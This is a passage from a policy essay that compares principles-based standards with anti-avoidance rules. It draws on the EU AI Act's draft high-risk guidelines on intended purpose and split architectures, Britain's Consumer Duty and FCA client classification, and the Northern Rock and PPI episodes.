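Unlike an anti-avoidance clause, a principles-based test can reach a provider that wasn't trying to avoid regulation, because it puts a broad standard into the rule itself. A law might, for example, cover every use that a provider could reasonably foresee. An authority would apply that standard to each product from the day it went on sale, and nobody would have to show why the provider chose its customers.

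The model clause in the previous section starts the provider's duties from a date the authority sets, whereas under a broad standard the provider has them all along, even before anyone examines the system. That makes the standard harder to escape, but also harsher on a provider that misread it in good faith.

The EU AI Act has no general standard of this kind for high-risk systems, because Annex III is a closed list. But the list depends on a system's intended purpose, and the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines interpret that term broadly enough that it works partly like a standard.

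### How the draft reads a provider's purpose

The European Commission would look at everything a provider writes about a system, including contracts, usage policies, manuals and advertising. If these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

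Suppose a company sells an office assistant whose terms of service forbid recruitment, but an example on its website shows a manager asking the assistant to pick the best three applicants from a folder of CVs. The exclusion fails, because under the draft "merely asserting" one isn't enough when the provider's examples promote the use. If the company deletes the example but still advertises the assistant for "every task in your business", the exclusion probably still fails, because it appears only in the terms of service. If the company also drops the slogan and repeats the exclusion in its manual, contracts and sales materials, the exclusion probably succeeds, even though the software can sort CVs just as well as before.

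Foreseeability therefore matters less than it first seems to. The draft separates intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. An employer who sorts CVs with the assistant despite clear and consistent warnings is misusing it, even if that use was predictable. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes the same point and advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

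A provider could follow that advice by rewriting its website and do nothing about the employers who already use the product for hiring. Leakage might still fall a little, because advertising attracts customers for the advertised use and some users read the instructions. A technical limit would reduce it more. In one of the European Commission's examples, a border authority's unmanned vessel carries a system that detects people and obstacles in the water. The system stays outside the border-control category if its provider has "technically limited" it to avoiding collisions, so that it never alerts a patrol. The office assistant's provider could similarly make it refuse to rank applicants, but the draft's general principles only require written limits that are clear and coherent.

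### Systems sold in parts

A provider might also try to escape the category by splitting a product into parts. The European Commission says it would assess such "split architectures" as a whole to prevent circumvention.

In one example, an AI module calculates from past data how often travellers on each route overstay their visas. A second module uses fixed rules to apply those rates to named travellers and flag some for extra checks. The first module produces only statistics and the second isn't an AI system, so neither is high-risk alone. The combination is high-risk because its purpose is to assess the risk posed by individuals. A component stays outside the high-risk category only if it is separable, goes into service independently and doesn't contribute to a high-risk purpose.

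The same reasoning covers groups of AI agents that pass work to one another. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls this a helpful signal because such setups are becoming more common.

This part of the draft is probably its strongest defence against avoidance, because an authority can examine how the modules fit together without having to establish anyone's intent. It is less clear what happens when separate companies sell the modules. If one firm sells route statistics to the travel industry and another sells a general rules engine, neither has configured its product for border control. A border force that combined the two would probably become the provider of its own high-risk system. The provider's duties would still apply, but they would fall on the border force, which knows the least about how the modules work.

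Two other examples show how much classification can still depend on how an output is described. Both involve a system that reads number plates and flags unusually long journeys. The system is high-risk if it alerts guards that a named traveller poses a heightened risk of irregular migration, but not if it only sends the vehicle for a technical inspection, even if guards then routinely check the passengers too. The difference is sensible because the second version gives the guards no judgement about anyone in the car. But a provider that knows the guards check everyone in a flagged car has a reason to sell the second version. The European Commission requires that the output be both framed and used strictly as vehicle logistics, so an authority could examine what guards do during the inspections.

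### What the test does to the airline case

Suppose the company's brochures show only check-in desks, but its sales staff give airlines a presentation on sending scores to border police, and the manual explains how to export the scores in the police's format. These materials contradict the company's restriction, so the authority could find that the tool's real purpose includes border control. It could then apply the high-risk duties without proving that the company wanted to avoid them. It would still have to connect the tool to use by the police or on their behalf, but the presentation would make that much easier.

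Now suppose the company sincerely intends the restriction. Every document describes a tool that airlines use for their own decisions, and the company has no contact with border forces. The tool would pass the draft's consistency test, even if the airlines refuse to board passengers with high scores. The statute's wording doesn't cover the airline version, and guidelines can interpret that wording but can't change it.

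In the third and hardest version of the case, the company says nothing about border forces, and some airlines volunteer their scores to the police. Anyone in the industry could have foreseen this, but a foreseeable use isn't automatically an intended one, so the tool would probably stay outside the category. If the company learned of the practice and began to mention it to new customers, the tool's intended purpose would change.

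The draft does offer the company a more reliable way to remove the risk than limiting its customers, which is to limit the system's output. In the European Commission's reading, a system that produces only aggregate staffing forecasts, with no output linked to identified individuals, isn't high-risk under the traveller-risk heading. The company could therefore build a version that predicts how many passengers on each flight will need a document check, and sell it to both airlines and border forces, since neither would receive a score for any person.

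The Act's ban on social scoring might cover the airline version, since it applies whether or not a public authority is involved. The European Commission warns that the ban may cover systems that rank migrants over time on their behaviour or other personal data to produce a general trustworthiness or risk score, especially if the score is used across contexts or leads to detrimental treatment. A passenger score used across airlines might meet those conditions, but one based on a single airline's own records and used for one flight would be unlikely to.

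Lawmakers could also write a fuller standard that classes a system as high-risk if its provider could reasonably foresee that its output would substantially influence whether an individual may enter the EU. That would cover an airline's refusal to board and the volunteered scores, whatever the company's motive, but not the staffing forecasts. It might also cover AI software that only reads passport expiry dates, because airlines already refuse passengers whose passports have expired. Someone would have to decide how much influence counts as substantial.

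The existing Act allows a narrower fix. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and, under certain conditions, can add new ones by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It could add passenger risk scoring by carriers. This would give providers a clear rule, but only after officials had noticed the problem.

### The objections from industry

The makers of general-purpose assistants worry most about the passage on broad positioning. Smith (2026) observes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the passage changes assumptions some people had made about how these products are classified. Many had assumed that the customer sets the purpose, so that an employer who used a general assistant for hiring would take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

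DLA Piper still thinks the draft largely confirms that view, but says it effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed tools. The firm warns that excluding high-risk uses consistently across all documents "may set a high bar", because many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

Providers can reasonably object that a company with a million business customers can't know how each one uses a text box, and that the duties on data and human oversight make more sense for a defined task. This objection is less convincing when a provider advertises its assistant for recruitment, because the provider chose that purpose itself. A provider that advertises no high-risk use but hasn't excluded all of them has a stronger case, since it might have to comply with rules for credit scoring, exam marking and border control just because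 its advertising was too general.

Lawyers also disagree about how much certainty the draft provides. Freshfields expects it to influence supervisors' views and significantly reduce the room for interpretation. DLA Piper says it is still unclear when a tool "materially influences" a decision, since software sold as a support function may determine the outcome in practice, especially if it filters people early. An employer might see only the ten candidates the software kept. Both firms may be right, because the draft's many examples help providers whose products resemble one of them much more than they help other providers.

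These views come from firms that sell compliance advice, so they show where clients may have trouble but not how much the test would cost them. The draft's wording could also still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), a newsletter issue, gave the end of 2026 as the target for adopting the final version.

### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain has gone further with broad standards in finance. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, prices, communication and customer support.

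One of those rules would be useful for AI. A firm that designs a financial product must define its target market and regularly check whether the product is reaching those people. If it says the product isn't for inexperienced investors, it must also check whether they are buying it. Applied to the traveller-scoring tool, a similar rule would make the company find out whether border forces were getting the scores, so it could no longer gain by not knowing.

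But the Duty protects retail customers, and a trader who becomes a professional client generally loses it along with the leverage limits. Even a broad standard can therefore depend on how users are classified, and a stricter one gives firms more to gain by moving customers out of the protected class. The Duty still applies until the customer is reclassified, so it gives the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) grounds to challenge a firm that pressures someone into giving up protection.

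The evidence from contracts for difference (CFDs) is mixed. The FCA's 2025 review of CFD providers under the Duty found that practice on fair value varied widely between firms. In October that year, more than two years after the Duty began, the FCA was still warning about firms that pushed investors to claim professional status. A general obligation to avoid foreseeable harm therefore didn't end the practice on its own, though this evidence can't establish how many more firms would have done the same without the Duty.

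### Judgement instead of a numerical test

In consultation paper CP25/36, published in December 2025, the FCA also proposed to rely more on judgement in deciding who counts as a professional client. It would abolish the numerical test and require firms to assess each client's expertise, experience and knowledge more fully. People with at least £10 million in investable assets could opt out of retail protection without that assessment.

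Frequent trading would then no longer count as skill, but the firm would still make the assessment and earn more from a client who passed. A supervisor can check the numerical test by counting trades, but checking the new one would mean reading the file and deciding whether the firm's conclusion was reasonable, which takes longer and leaves more room for argument.

The £10 million route is a bright-line test that few people would try to game, since hardly anyone can acquire £10 million just to get more leverage. Clients with that much money can usually survive a large loss, though wealth doesn't prove understanding. A law can therefore use a numerical threshold for the clear cases and judgement for the rest.

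AI law could copy that combination but not the number, because an airline's wealth does not protect a passenger who receives a wrong score. A comparable bright line would have to be based on the people affected. For instance, the law could automatically exempt systems that never produce an output about an identifiable person, while authorities applied a broader test to systems that do.

### What happened before 2008

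Britain had already tried principles-based supervision. In the years before the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA later replaced, chose to rely more on its eleven general principles for firms and less on detailed rules. The principles included duties to keep adequate financial resources and to treat customers fairly.

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it needed emergency support and its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The principles plainly required a bank to manage this risk. The FSA's internal audit, published in 2008, found that its supervisors had not followed up rigorously on the weakness in the bank's business model, that too few people were supervising the bank, and that their managers hadn't properly checked the quality of their work.

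Hector Sants, then the FSA's chief executive, concluded in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The agency began to supervise firms more closely and became more willing to challenge their decisions.

Detailed rules failed in that crisis too, so the principles alone cannot be blamed. The bank conduits that collapsed in the same months had exploited precise capital rules, down to the definition of default. Northern Rock is better evidence about supervision than about principles, because the FSA had a suitable principle but too few people to apply it.

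A later dispute shows what an authority can achieve by enforcing a principle. British banks had sold payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job, to many people who could never have claimed on it. The banks argued in court that the FSA couldn't use its general principles to add to the specific sales rules. The High Court rejected that argument in 2011, so complying with the letter of those rules did not protect the banks, and firms eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation.

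But the payments came years after many of the sales. They also show why firms fear broad standards, since the banks believed they were being held to requirements nobody had spelled out. An AI provider could make the same complaint if an authority decided in 2029 that a use had been foreseeable in 2027.

### Who would apply the test in Europe

The FSA was one agency in one country, whereas many national authorities will apply the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission expects a high-risk classification to have the same effect in every member state. But authorities may not classify a system the same way, and a test based on a provider's "overall presentation" makes agreement less likely than a test based on a number. One authority might accept an airline brochure as a sincere limit on the system's use, while another might see the word "security" in it and suspect that the system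 is meant for border control.

The guidelines should reduce such differences even though they aren't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded expects them to influence how national authorities read the classification rules from 2027. A ruling by the Court of Justice would settle more, but a dispute would have to reach the court first. Until then, a cautious provider might follow the strictest authority, while a bolder one might launch first in a country whose authority has few staff and hope the product is well established before anyone objects.

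Checking how a system is used is also harder than reading the provider's documents. To learn whether airlines pass scores to border police, an authority needs inspectors who can get usage records, understand what the software produces and question customers who may not want to answer. Without such inspectors, the authority can only check whether the provider's documents, such as its brochures and contracts, agree with each other, and a provider can pass that check by making them consistent.
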